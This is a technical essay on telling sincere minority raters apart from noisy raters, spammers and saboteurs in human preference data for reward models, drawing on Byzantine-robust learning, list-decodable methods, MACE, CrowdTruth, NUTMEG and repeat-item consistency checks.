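If raters pick the answer their group prefers 80% of the time, a majority rater and a minority rater agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs where the groups prefer the same answer, and on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs where they differ. If the groups prefer the same answer on 70% of pairs, the two raters agree on 57.2% overall. A noisy rater who picks the majority's answer 62% of the time on every pair also agrees with a majority rater on 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 57.2% of pairs. A filter based on agreement with the majority therefore can't separate these minority raters from the noisy ones.

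The two kinds of rater differ in how often they agree with their own kind.

| | Majority rater | Minority rater | Noisy rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 68% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Minority rater | 57.2% | 68% | 52.9% |
| Noisy rater | 57.2% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

Minority raters agree with each other as often as majority raters do, because they share a set of preferences. Noisy raters make their errors independently, so they agree with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

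Detecting the difference takes a fair amount of data. For two raters, telling 68% agreement from 52.9% takes about 82 pairs that both have judged, if the test has a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. Many datasets would have far fewer. If each rater judges 200 pairs chosen at random from 10,000, two raters have four in common on average, and each would have to judge about 900 to reach 82. The developer would need far fewer judgments if every rater got the same 82 pairs.

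Testing raters two at a time also produces many false alarms. Among 20 minority and 20 noisy raters there are 780 pairs, of which 590 include at least one noisy rater and have no real excess agreement. A 5% test would still flag about 30 of those. A developer would do better to look for a group whose members all tend to agree with one another, which also combines the evidence from many small overlaps. The 20 minority raters form 190 pairs, so if each pair rated four of the same items, there are 760 chances to agree or disagree, although these are not fully independent.

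High agreement within a group is good evidence against independent random error, but it can have causes other than sincere preferences. Raters would also agree if they all misread an instruction in the same way or always chose the longer answer. Spammers who always click on the left agree 100% of the time if everyone sees the answers in the same order, and 50% of the time if the order is randomized for each rater.

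Saboteurs who coordinate to imitate the minority also reach 68% agreement. Saboteurs who have never been in contact reach it too if they all reverse the majority's preferences, because they start from the same preferences.

### Workers and raters

A closely related problem arises in distributed learning, where many machines, called workers, train one model together. Each worker keeps its own data and repeatedly sends a central server a gradient, the direction in which its data would move the model. Some workers may be Byzantine, meaning faulty or malicious. These workers can send anything, and the server has no record of which ones they are.

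A rater corresponds to a worker, their comparisons to the worker's data, and their influence on the scores to the worker's gradient. An adversarial rater corresponds to a Byzantine worker, and a sincere minority rater to an honest worker whose data differ from the others'. Errami and Bergou (2024) themselves connect this to people in *Tolerating Outliers*. They warn that standard defences may shut minorities out of joint training when their views are very different, and that a diagnostic model that hospitals train together could miss what their records contain about rare diseases.

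The usual goal is a model that minimises the average loss over the honest workers, where loss measures how badly the model fits the data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, explain that no method can guarantee a good result unless the differences among honest workers are bounded. If honest workers could differ without limit, the server would have no reason to reject any message as too strange to be honest. Their bound has two parts. The average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average must be at most

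G² + B² × (size of the honest average gradient)².

G limits the differences that remain even when the model fits the honest workers as well as possible, and B allows larger differences when the model fits badly.

On a contested pair in the example, a majority rater's average pull toward the majority's answer is 0.8 − σ(d), where d is now the current score gap, and a minority rater's is 0.2 − σ(d). These differ by 0.6 whatever d is. If everyone is honest and judges the pair equally often, G² = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.0576 and B = 0.

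If f of the n workers are Byzantine, Allouah and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee a limited error only when

f/n < 1/(2 + B²),

and that even then the worst-case excess loss is at least

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²,

where μ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. With B = 0, the first condition is the familiar limit of one half. With B² = 2, a method can fail once a quarter of the workers are Byzantine. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave each worker images of only one digit. All four robust methods they tried failed consistently once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

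The proof compares two situations in which the server receives identical comparisons. In the example of 100 raters, up to 20 can be saboteurs. In the first situation, the 20 dissenters are sincere, and 20 of the people voting with the majority are saboteurs adding to its vote. In the second, the 20 dissenters are the saboteurs and everyone else is sincere. On a contested pair, the best single score gap for the sincere raters is 0.62 in the first situation and 1.39 in the second, so any gap the developer chooses is wrong by at least 0.38 in one of the two.

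### The cost of guarding against absent attackers

A developer may guard against 20 saboteurs just in case. But Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the more Byzantine workers a method can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when every worker is honest.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, state the size of this cost. They use a standard definition of robustness. A method that tolerates t Byzantine workers must produce a result close to the average of any n − t workers, with a squared error of at most κ times the variance among those workers. When nobody is Byzantine, κ can't be smaller than

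t/(n − t).

For 100 workers, this is 0.11 if the method tolerates 10 attackers, 0.25 if it tolerates 20 and 0.67 if it tolerates 40.

The example shows why. With enough comparisons, the 80 majority raters all have the same average pull on a contested pair, so the variance among them is zero. The definition then allows no error, so a method that tolerates 20 saboteurs must return exactly the pull of the 80. It has to ignore the 20 dissenters completely, even if all of them are sincere. The average pull of all 100 raters is 0.12 lower than the method's result. The square of this difference is 0.0144, which equals 0.25 × 0.0576, the smallest error the formula permits.

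Such a method would set the contested gap to 1.39, the value for the majority alone. Crowd-BT and TriTrust-PBRL leave the minority some influence in the example, so neither can offer a guarantee this strong against 20 arbitrary raters.

Tolerating too few attackers can be worse, because Chen and colleagues prove that the error can then be arbitrarily large. They also prove that when t is at least f, the actual number of Byzantine workers, the best possible κ is of the order t/(n − f − t). They tested this by training an image classifier across 16 workers with a trimmed mean, which removes the t highest and t lowest values of each number before averaging.

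When the clients held very different mixtures of images and none of them attacked, accuracy fell from 65.6% with no trimming to 43.4% with t = 7. When their data were much more alike, it fell only from 80.2% to 77.9%. With four attackers and very different data, accuracy was 54.6% at t = 4 but 11.5% at t = 3, close to guessing among ten categories. The attackers sent random noise, a crude form of sabotage, so the experiment is better evidence about the harm from excessive trimming than about skilled attacks.

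### How far the theory applies to raters

The argument from two identical situations applies fully to raters. In the proof by Allouah and colleagues, the Byzantine workers behave exactly like honest workers with different data. A saboteur can do the same by answering as a sincere dissenter would. The Byzantine clients also behave honestly in Chen and colleagues' proof of the corresponding limit on training.

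The specific numbers transfer less well, because a Byzantine worker can send a gradient of any size at every step, while a rater can only choose between two answers. The nearest equivalent to a malicious rater is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a worker's data but the worker processes it correctly. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that arbitrary messages can do more harm than poisoned data. Guarantees against Byzantine workers should therefore hold for raters if the developer combines the raters' pulls on the model in the same way, but they may require more caution than necessary.

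Plain averaging can be the safer choice. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) studies attackers who can only change the labels in some workers' data. If the workers' data differ enough, plain averaging has a smaller worst-case error than leading robust methods.

In a variation on the example, 70 raters belong to the majority, 20 belong to the minority, and 10 are saboteurs who reverse the majority's preferences on every pair. The developer wants the score gaps that would come from pooling the 90 sincere raters. A filter that removes everyone outside the majority matches these gaps exactly on shared pairs but misses by 0.69 on contested ones. Pooling all 100 raters misses by 0.34 on shared pairs and 0.20 on contested ones. The filter has the smaller average error if fewer than about 41% of pairs are contested, and pooling everyone does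 better above that.

Errami and Bergou propose a compromise that restores discarded workers but gives them less weight the further they are from the robust result. A saboteur who copies the minority would receive the same weight as a minority rater.

Fully meeting this theory's goal would still not give the minority what it wants, because the goal is a single model that fits the honest participants on average. With no saboteurs, that model is the ordinary pooled fit.

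### Returning several candidate answers

A method can avoid choosing between groups by returning more than one result. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which only a fraction of the data is real and the rest may be anything, including an attacker's work. If half the data are real, the other half could be an exact copy, shifted. No method could then tell which half is real, but it could return a result for each.

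List-decodable learning returns a short list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. The list needs about 1/α candidates, where α is the smallest share of raters that the guarantee covers. To be sure of representing any group that makes up at least a fifth of the raters, a developer would set α to 0.2 and get a list of about five. The developer must choose α in advance, and smaller groups have no guarantee.

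The method works because bad data that resemble the real data move the estimate only slightly, while bad data different enough to move it far form a separate cluster. Charikar and colleagues first give each data point its own estimate, with a penalty that keeps the estimates near one another. They remove points that fit poorly with this penalty, then cluster the remaining estimates and repeat the process within each cluster. Each final cluster gives one candidate estimate.

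To apply this to raters, a developer could give everyone the same set of pairs and record each person's choices as a list of zeros and ones. The majority and minority would then have different average lists. With 100 pairs, 30 of them contested, the distance between the two averages is 0.6 × √30 = 3.3. With 1,000 pairs, 300 of them contested, it is 10.4. The error that Charikar and colleagues guarantee for the best candidate doesn't grow with the number of pairs, so longer lists separate the groups better. But the theorem also requires the number of raters to be at least the number of pairs divided by α. With α = 0.2, 100 pairs require at least 500 raters, and 1,000 pairs require at least 5,000.

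The guarantee is much weaker for fitting a reward model directly. Charikar and colleagues analyze a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the loss used in a Bradley–Terry fit, and find that their bound is essentially uninformative, since a model that gave every answer the same score could satisfy it. Their results therefore support looking for groups in raters' choices before training a reward model for each group, but they don't show that those models would be accurate.

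### Small groups outnumbered by outliers

Spammers and saboteurs may also outnumber a minority. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*. Suppose 70% of raters belong to the majority, 10% belong to a minority, and 20% are saboteurs. The saboteurs can split into two teams and imitate two further minorities of 10% each. A developer would then see one large group and three small ones, and couldn't tell from the data which small group is real.

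To include every real group, the list must contain at least

k + ε/w

candidates, where k is the number of real groups, ε is the share of outliers and w is the share of the smallest real group. In this case, the minimum is 2 + 0.2/0.1 = 4. The earlier list-decodable methods would need about 1/w = 10, because they treat every other group as outliers when they look for one.

Dmitriev and colleagues get close to the minimum with a two-stage procedure. The first stage uses an older method to find rough centres for possible groups, then draws a narrow and a wide circle around each. If the wide circle contains at most twice as many points as the narrow one, the cluster is compact enough to separate from the rest. The second stage analyses each separated set on its own. It tries many possible group sizes, because the data don't show the true size, and keeps only candidates with enough points nearby.

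The user must set a minimum size for the groups that matter, and the strongest guarantees also require the groups to be well separated. Dmitriev and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with seven groups, each making up 2% to 30% of the points, and 12% outliers. The procedure clearly beat the older list-decodable method and did at least as well as common clustering tools. They caution that these tests don't show how it would perform on real data, where the true groups are seldom known.

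### Choosing from the list

A developer who needs a single reward model still has to pick a candidate from the list. Charikar and colleagues suggest using a small set of verified data that certainly come from the population of interest. The number of data points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a few may be enough. In the example, a developer with 11 verified comparisons on contested pairs would choose correctly between the majority's and the minority's scores about 99% of the time. Comparisons on shared pairs wouldn't help, because both candidates predict the same choices.

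However, verified data can't make the candidates on a list more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so the answer chosen from them was rough too.

"Verified" is harder to define for preferences than for facts. A developer can check a sum or a date directly, but a comparison on a contested pair counts as verified only if the developer has established the rater's sincerity by other means, such as careful recruitment or outside checks that the rater's answers are stable and deliberate. Account and payment records might also help the developer detect a coordinated group that the comparisons alone wouldn't reveal.

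The result depends largely on whom the developer verifies. If it verifies only its own staff, it will select the candidate that best matches the staff's preferences and reject a sincere minority along with the saboteurs. To find out whether a small group is sincere, the developer has to verify people who hold that group's views. If both groups prove sincere, the verified comparisons support two candidates, and the developer has to decide whether the system should serve one group, both separately, or a compromise between them.

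## Tests of rater filters where the spammers are known

If a dataset includes verified spammers, a researcher can test a filter by running it without the spammer labels, then counting how many spammers and how many genuine raters it removes.

Few datasets identify spammers and keep their answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two. Many of the others never recorded who the spammers were, several had lost the spammers' answers, and the creators of three had removed only one rater each. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another dataset of human feedback, don't mark spammers, and a set of crowdsourced preference tests from 2011 was no longer available. In the two usable datasets, raters gave each item a category or a number instead of comparing items.

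### Two datasets with marked spammers

DICES-350 consists of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023). 123 raters in the United States judged every conversation by answering 16 safety questions with "no", "yes" or "unsure". A single "yes" made the rater's overall label "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues flagged 19 raters (15%) for low-quality work, for instance because they worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

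A safety expert also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them, usually by calling a conversation unsafe when the majority did not. A filter that treats the majority's label as correct would therefore classify a rater who always matched the expert as unreliable.

The other dataset is a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked 207 people about their pay, their privacy and the requests they receive. Two of the researchers read the written answers and looked for signs of spam, such as incoherent text, text copied from the question, or text identical to someone else's. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of the survey's questions, which ask for opinions on a seven-point scale and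 so have no correct answers. They counted 40 respondents (19%) as spammers.

Neither set of spammer labels is fully reliable. The DICES-350 labels depend partly on the ratings themselves, so using these labels to test whether spammers repeat one answer would be circular. The MTurk labels avoid this problem because they are based on text the raters wrote, but someone who wrote carelessly may still have rated honestly, and a spammer who wrote fluently, perhaps with a chatbot, may have passed as genuine. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may be in the wrong category.

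### How MACE, CrowdTruth and kappa score a rater

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) assumes that every item has one true label. Each rater gives that label with probability θ, the rater's competence. Otherwise the rater chooses a label according to a personal habit, such as always picking the first option, that does not depend on the true label. MACE estimates the true labels, competences and habits together by searching for the values that make the recorded labels most probable.

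CrowdTruth scores raters by agreement. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) defines a rater's quality as their average agreement with other individual raters, multiplied by the similarity between their labels and everyone else's combined labels. Items on which raters mostly agree count for more, as do raters who already have high scores. The algorithm recalculates all the scores until they settle.

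Weighting by item is meant to protect people who disagree about unclear cases. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item that 19 raters label A and one labels B. The item has a clarity score of 0.90, because 90% of all pairs of raters agree on it. If the 20 raters had split evenly, the clarity score would be 0.47, and disagreement would count against a rater about half as much. The weighting therefore protects large minorities most and lone dissenters least.

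Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. In its simplest form it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Fleisig and colleagues gave each rater the average of their kappas with all other raters.

The table shows the three scores for the 100 raters in the earlier example, who compare pairs of answers in random order. The calculations assume plenty of data and, for MACE, estimated true labels that match the majority's preferences. The CrowdTruth scores come from the first round of calculation. The last two rows each add one rater to the pool.

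| Rater | MACE competence | CrowdTruth quality | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Minority rater | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Noisy rater | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Spammer (random) | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

MACE can't distinguish the minority rater from the noisy one. The other two methods rank the minority rater slightly above the noisy one, because minority raters agree with one another. But all three rank every minority rater below every majority rater. Using any of them to remove the lowest-scoring fifth of the original 100 raters, none of whom is a spammer, would remove exactly the 20 people in the minority.

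Hovy and colleagues had good evidence for MACE on tasks with correct answers. On three language tasks that experts had also labelled, MACE's estimates of raters' competence correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.90 or higher, while average kappa correlated at 0.13 to 0.80. Hovy and colleagues also warned against removing raters for low agreement. Removing the person who disagrees most always raises agreement among the rest, so the method has no natural stopping point until one rater is left. MACE was designed to weight raters differently without discarding anyone, although later researchers have used its scores to remove raters.

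### What happened when the lowest scorers were removed

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by each score and removed them from the bottom up, with random removal as a baseline. They first measured accuracy, the share of all raters that a filter correctly classifies as spammers or genuine. Removing nobody gives 85% accuracy on DICES-350 and 81% on the MTurk survey, because most raters are genuine. A filter improves on this only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers.

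On the MTurk survey, no filter was more accurate than removing nobody, and at least half of the raters removed at every cutoff were genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were more accurate than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, but CrowdTruth quickly fell below that baseline as it removed more raters. The best results came from removing only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters, or two to five people. Even if all five were spammers, accuracy would rise only to 89%, and 14 of the 19 spammers would remain.

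Accuracy gives equal weight to removing a genuine rater and keeping a spammer, but some developers would consider one worse than the other. If 40% of the people a filter removed from the MTurk survey were spammers, the filter would be finding spammers at twice the rate of random removal, but it would still lower accuracy because most of the people it removed would be genuine raters.

Fleisig and colleagues tested more directly whether filtering brings the data closer to the views of genuine raters. For each item, they compared the average label of the remaining raters with that of all genuine raters. On the MTurk survey, the difference between the two averages changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of raters, then grew. On DICES-350, it grew fastest with CrowdTruth. Every method eventually increased the difference.

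Filtering can do more harm than the spammers do. Suppose 80 of 100 genuine raters call a conversation safe and 20 call it unsafe, and another 20 people always click "safe". With everyone included, 17% of the labels are "unsafe", close to the 20% among genuine raters. If a filter removes the 20 dissenters and keeps the spammers, the share falls to zero.

Most filters also reduced the variety of labels. Fleisig and colleagues measured this partly by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives an item the same label and highest when the labels are evenly spread. CrowdTruth reduced entropy more than MACE and kappa did. The overall standard deviation of the labels fell with all three filters on the MTurk survey, but only CrowdTruth consistently reduced it on DICES-350. The growing error against genuine raters is better evidence that filters removed sincere dissent than the loss of variety is, because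 removing people who click at random would also reduce variety.

### Why the filters missed most spammers

Most of the marked spammers scored well within the range of genuine raters. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, used the same label unusually often. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that, on subjective tasks, spammers are often less random than genuine raters, although the filters are based on the opposite assumption.

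The evidence that most spammers look ordinary is stronger than the evidence that detectable spammers give fixed answers. The first claim holds in the MTurk survey, where the spammer labels came from a separate source. The second depends more on DICES-350, where giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons for flagging a rater.

The way DICES-350 combines its questions may also make random clicking look like repeating a single answer. A rater who chose "no", "yes" or "unsure" at random for all 16 questions would answer "yes" at least once in 99.8% of conversations, so their overall label would almost always be "unsafe". Fleisig and colleagues used one three-point label per rater and conversation, so their analysis could not distinguish this rater from one who gave the same answer every time.

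They also ran tests with artificial spammers, whose behaviour was known. When these spammers answered at random, all three filters did clearly better than removing nobody, and accuracy peaked when the number of people removed equalled the number of spammers. When the spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE identified the spammers perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the MTurk survey.

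A rater who always gives the most common answer can agree with others often. With the label proportions in DICES-350, a rater who always says "safe" matches about 60% of other raters' labels, while one who picks labels at random in the same proportions matches only 47%. This explains why CrowdTruth gives fixed spammers fairly good scores.

Kappa's failure is harder to explain. It corrects for chance, so a rater who never varies should have a kappa of zero with anyone who does. But for two raters who both always say "safe", the formula becomes zero divided by zero. How the software handled that case may have affected the ranking, which would fit kappa's better performance on the real spammers in DICES-350.

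MACE failed on the MTurk survey because answers to most questions clustered around the same point on the scale. MACE treated that point as the true answer, so spammers who always chose it looked perfectly competent, while genuine respondents with other opinions looked less competent.

When raters compare answers, randomising the order gives some protection against people who always click on the same side. But a spammer who always picks the longer answer could still look competent if most raters tend to prefer longer answers.

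The filters also had more complete data than most comparison datasets provide, since every rater judged every item. The exact 2–4% cutoff probably won't carry over to other datasets, because it comes from two datasets with different tasks and shares of spammers. The scores' bias toward typical raters follows from how the methods work, so it should appear in other datasets too.

### NUTMEG estimates separate answers for each group

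MACE measures every rater against a single set of true labels. NUTMEG, which Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens introduced in *NUTMEG* (2025), gives each group of raters its own true label for every item. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, places NUTMEG in the same family as Dawid and Skene's method.

The developer supplies the labels and says which group each rater belongs to. NUTMEG then assumes that the labels arose in the following way. For each item, every group has a true label t, and before seeing the data all labels are equally likely. A rater from the group copies t with probability θ and otherwise answers out of habit. The chance that the rater gives label a is therefore

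θ + (1 − θ) × h(a) if a is the group's true label, and
(1 − θ) × h(a) if it isn't,

where h(a) is how often the rater's habit produces a. The fitting procedure looks for the competences and habits that make the recorded labels most probable, taking all possible true labels into account. If all raters belonged to one group, the model would be the same as MACE.

In the example of 100 raters, this solves the problem shown in the table above. Minority raters choose their own group's preferred answer 80% of the time on every pair, so their competence rises from 0.24 to 0.60, the same as the majority's. A noisy rater in the majority group stays at 0.24.

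Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew every true label and every rater's competence. They created 150 raters, assigned 80% to a majority and 20% to a minority, and gave each rater a spamming rate, the chance of answering an item at random. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five ratings, so each rater gave about 17 on average. The two groups had opposite true labels on some items. The team varied the share of these items from 0 to 100% and the average spamming rate from 0 to 25%.

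Majority voting, MACE, Dawid–Skene and two related methods recovered the majority's labels well, but got worse at recovering the minority's as divisive items became more common. This is unavoidable, because a method that assigns one label per item can't be right for both groups when they disagree. If 30% of items are divisive and the method always recovers the majority's label, it is right for the minority on only 70% of items. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups, with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

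The model was still less accurate for the minority, mainly because it had less data about them. With five raters drawn from this pool, about 32% of items get no minority rater and another 42% get exactly one. When a lone minority rater disagrees with the majority, the model can use only that person's other ratings to estimate whether the answer is spam. As the average spamming rate rose from 0 to 25%, accuracy for the minority fell by 4.22% on average.

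NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. This is good evidence that allowing for group differences helps identify careless raters when the groups are known. The size of the advantage on real data is less certain, because the average includes extreme simulations in which the groups disagreed about most or all items.

The model also overestimated the number of divisive items when there were few and underestimated it when nearly all items were divisive. Spam made both errors worse. A developer could therefore find disagreement between two groups that want much the same thing.

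Another simulation had 10% spam and 20% divisive items. NUTMEG correctly identified 92% of the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of the pool and each item had five ratings. Copying the majority's labels would have been right 80% of the time. With a minority of 10%, NUTMEG needed more than 15 ratings per item to do as well. Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group rates enough items rather than just collecting more ratings overall.

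NUTMEG can estimate a group's label for an item that nobody in the group has rated, using items on which the other groups gave similar answers. In the example of 100 raters, the minority agrees with the majority on 70% of pairs, so the estimate would match the majority's answer on every pair that no minority rater had seen. It would therefore be wrong on all the contested pairs among them. Ivey and colleagues left these estimates out of their training experiment to avoid adding errors.

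### NUTMEG on real ratings

The training experiment used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated how polite or offensive texts were and reported their gender, age, race and education. Ivey and colleagues trained a small language model to predict each group's labels, separately for each of the four characteristics. They then compared the predictions with the ratings of people left out of the training data.

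For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or each rater's original labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think demographic groups did not differ systematically on that task. They read the texts and found most of them highly subjective. For example, some people of any age or gender might find an encouraging message offensive because it contains swearing.

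The politeness result suggests that group labels can preserve useful information, but it doesn't show that NUTMEG removed spammers. POPQUORN doesn't label any raters as spammers, and according to Fleisig and colleagues, its creators removed only one rater. The test ratings may contain spam too. Ivey and colleagues also left out groups that supplied 5% or less of the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how NUTMEG would treat the smallest minorities.

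### Unknown and divided groups

NUTMEG relies on the recorded groups being correct, but raters often supply their own demographic information. In a survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% of MTurk workers said that questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully, while 42% said this about gender and 32% about education. The survey didn't measure how often these workers lie, so the share of false answers in a given dataset could be much lower.

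Even a fairly small share of false reports can do damage when one group is much larger than the other. If 25% of each group in the example report belonging to the other, the recorded minority consists of 15 real minority raters and 20 majority raters. Most members of this recorded group prefer the majority's answer on contested pairs, so NUTMEG would probably take that answer as the group's true label. The 15 would again look less competent than the rest of the group. With groups of these sizes, majority raters outnumber real minority raters in the recorded minority once the share of false reports passes 20%.

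NUTMEG also assumes that all members of a group have the same true label for each item. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than this. Aroyo and colleagues found that some racial groups in DICES-350 had more internal agreement than others. Suppose the 100 raters are 50 women and 50 men, and 16 of the women and 4 of the men hold the minority preference. Dividing the raters by gender still gives all 20 the same low competence as under MACE, because most people in both groups prefer the majority's answer.

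Both models also assume that a rater who tries will always give the true label, which is a problem for comparisons. If two answers are almost equally good, careful raters from the same group will often choose differently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only 55% of raters are expected to choose the better answer when the score gap is 0.2. A rater who received many close pairs would therefore look less competent than one who received clear ones. Crowd-BT avoids this because its formula includes the score gap. A version of NUTMEG for comparisons could do the same by estimating a set of scores for each group instead of one true label per item.

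When the groups are unknown, a developer could try to infer them from the ratings. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how much they agree, and cites an earlier model that learns communities of raters and their reliability together. Ivey and colleagues suggest using such clusters in NUTMEG but haven't tested this. Clustering would remove the need for demographic questions and could find a minority that is spread across demographic groups. It could also put people who always pick the longer answer into a group of their own. NUTMEG would then treat the longer answer as that group's true label and score its members as highly competent.

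## Checking whether one rater's answers are stable and deliberate

A developer can also ask a rater to judge the same pair of answers twice. A random guess will often change, while a settled opinion usually won't, even if nobody else shares it. Such checks need data that most preference datasets lack, such as repeated questions, response times or written reasons.

### Asking the same question twice

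Suppose each rater in the example judges a pair again after forgetting it. A minority rater picks their preferred answer 80% of the time, so the two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The table gives this probability for each kind of rater, including when the developer swaps the left and right answers the second time.

| Rater | Same order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 68% | 68% |
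| Minority rater | 68% | 68% |
| Noisy rater | 53% | 53% |
| Spammer (random) | 50% | 50% |
| Spammer (always left) | 100% | 0% |
| Spammer (always the longer answer) | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial rater | 68% | 68% |

Asking raters the same questions again distinguishes those with minority preferences from those who answer noisily, which overall agreement with the majority cannot do. It doesn't detect adversaries who reverse the majority's preferences, because their answers are as consistent as the majority's. It also misses spammers who follow a fixed rule about response length, because their answers are perfectly consistent.

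The 68% figure is based on the assumption that all the randomness lies within each person. People may instead hold fixed opinions that differ from pair to pair. A careful rater would then repeat their answers nearly every time and be much easier to tell from a noisy one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repetition with the more usual check, in which an expert judges some of the rater's pairs. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of pairs and flips a coin on the rest. The noisy rater in the example fits this description with η = 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. The rater should agree with the expert on a share

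(1 + cη)/2

of pairs, where c measures how closely the rater's preferences resemble the expert's. If the expert belongs to the majority, c is 0.36 for a majority rater and 0.144 for a minority rater. A fully attentive minority rater then agrees with the expert on 57.2% of pairs. A company that assumed c = 0.36 for everyone would conclude that this person was guessing on 60% of them.

For repeated pairs, the expected share of matches is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ accounts for attentive raters who change their minds. The formula doesn't depend on other raters' preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculate that on three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater, because so many comparisons are close. Repeating pairs required fewer over a wide range of conditions. But their model assumes every careless choice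 is a coin flip, so it doesn't cover spammers who follow a fixed rule.

Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone wildly inconsistent but not to make finer distinctions. If raters had to match their earlier answers on at least 12 of 20 repeats, 16% of majority and minority raters in the example would fail and 34% of noisy raters would pass. Reliably telling a 68% match rate from a 53% one takes about 82 repeats. The five raters above would have 100 repeats each, but someone who judged only 200 items would have 10.

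### Four types of response and four tests

These recommendations rest on the argument that recorded choices vary in how much they reveal about a person's values, from nothing to a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whichever features of the question stand out, and it may change when other features stand out. A measurement artifact results from a failure of the task, such as a rater misreading the scale. A genuine preference stays the same over time and across different wordings, though it may be weak.

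The team would drop or downweight non-attitudes, use constructed preferences cautiously while improving the questions, and fix the task or screen raters when artifacts appear. It would use only genuine preferences directly for training, with pluralistic methods where people differ.

To tell the types apart, they propose four consistency tests:

- The temporal test repeats an identical item later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
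- The framing test rewords an item without changing its meaning. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
- The order test swaps the positions of two answers, and catches people who click by position or settle for the first acceptable answer.
- The cross-item test checks whether a rater takes a coherent position across several questions about the same value.

Framing tests cost more than plain repeats because someone has to write pairs that are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate the combined extra cost of repeats and rewordings at 15–25% of an annotation budget.

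None of the four detects raters who understand the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, and a developer would attribute their disagreement entirely to values when it is partly about the meaning of a word. Detecting this requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups, which belong to a more thorough program that adds at least 50% to the cost.

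### Unstable ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains people's scores for chatbot replies in conversation. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to write prompts at graded levels of harm, then selected mostly from the middle of that range, where they expected people to disagree.

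Few raters in either dataset saw the same item twice, so the team used software that measures similarity of meaning to find near-matches. The team required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no prompt repeats. A rater's two scores for a similar pair counted as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater. By this measure, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

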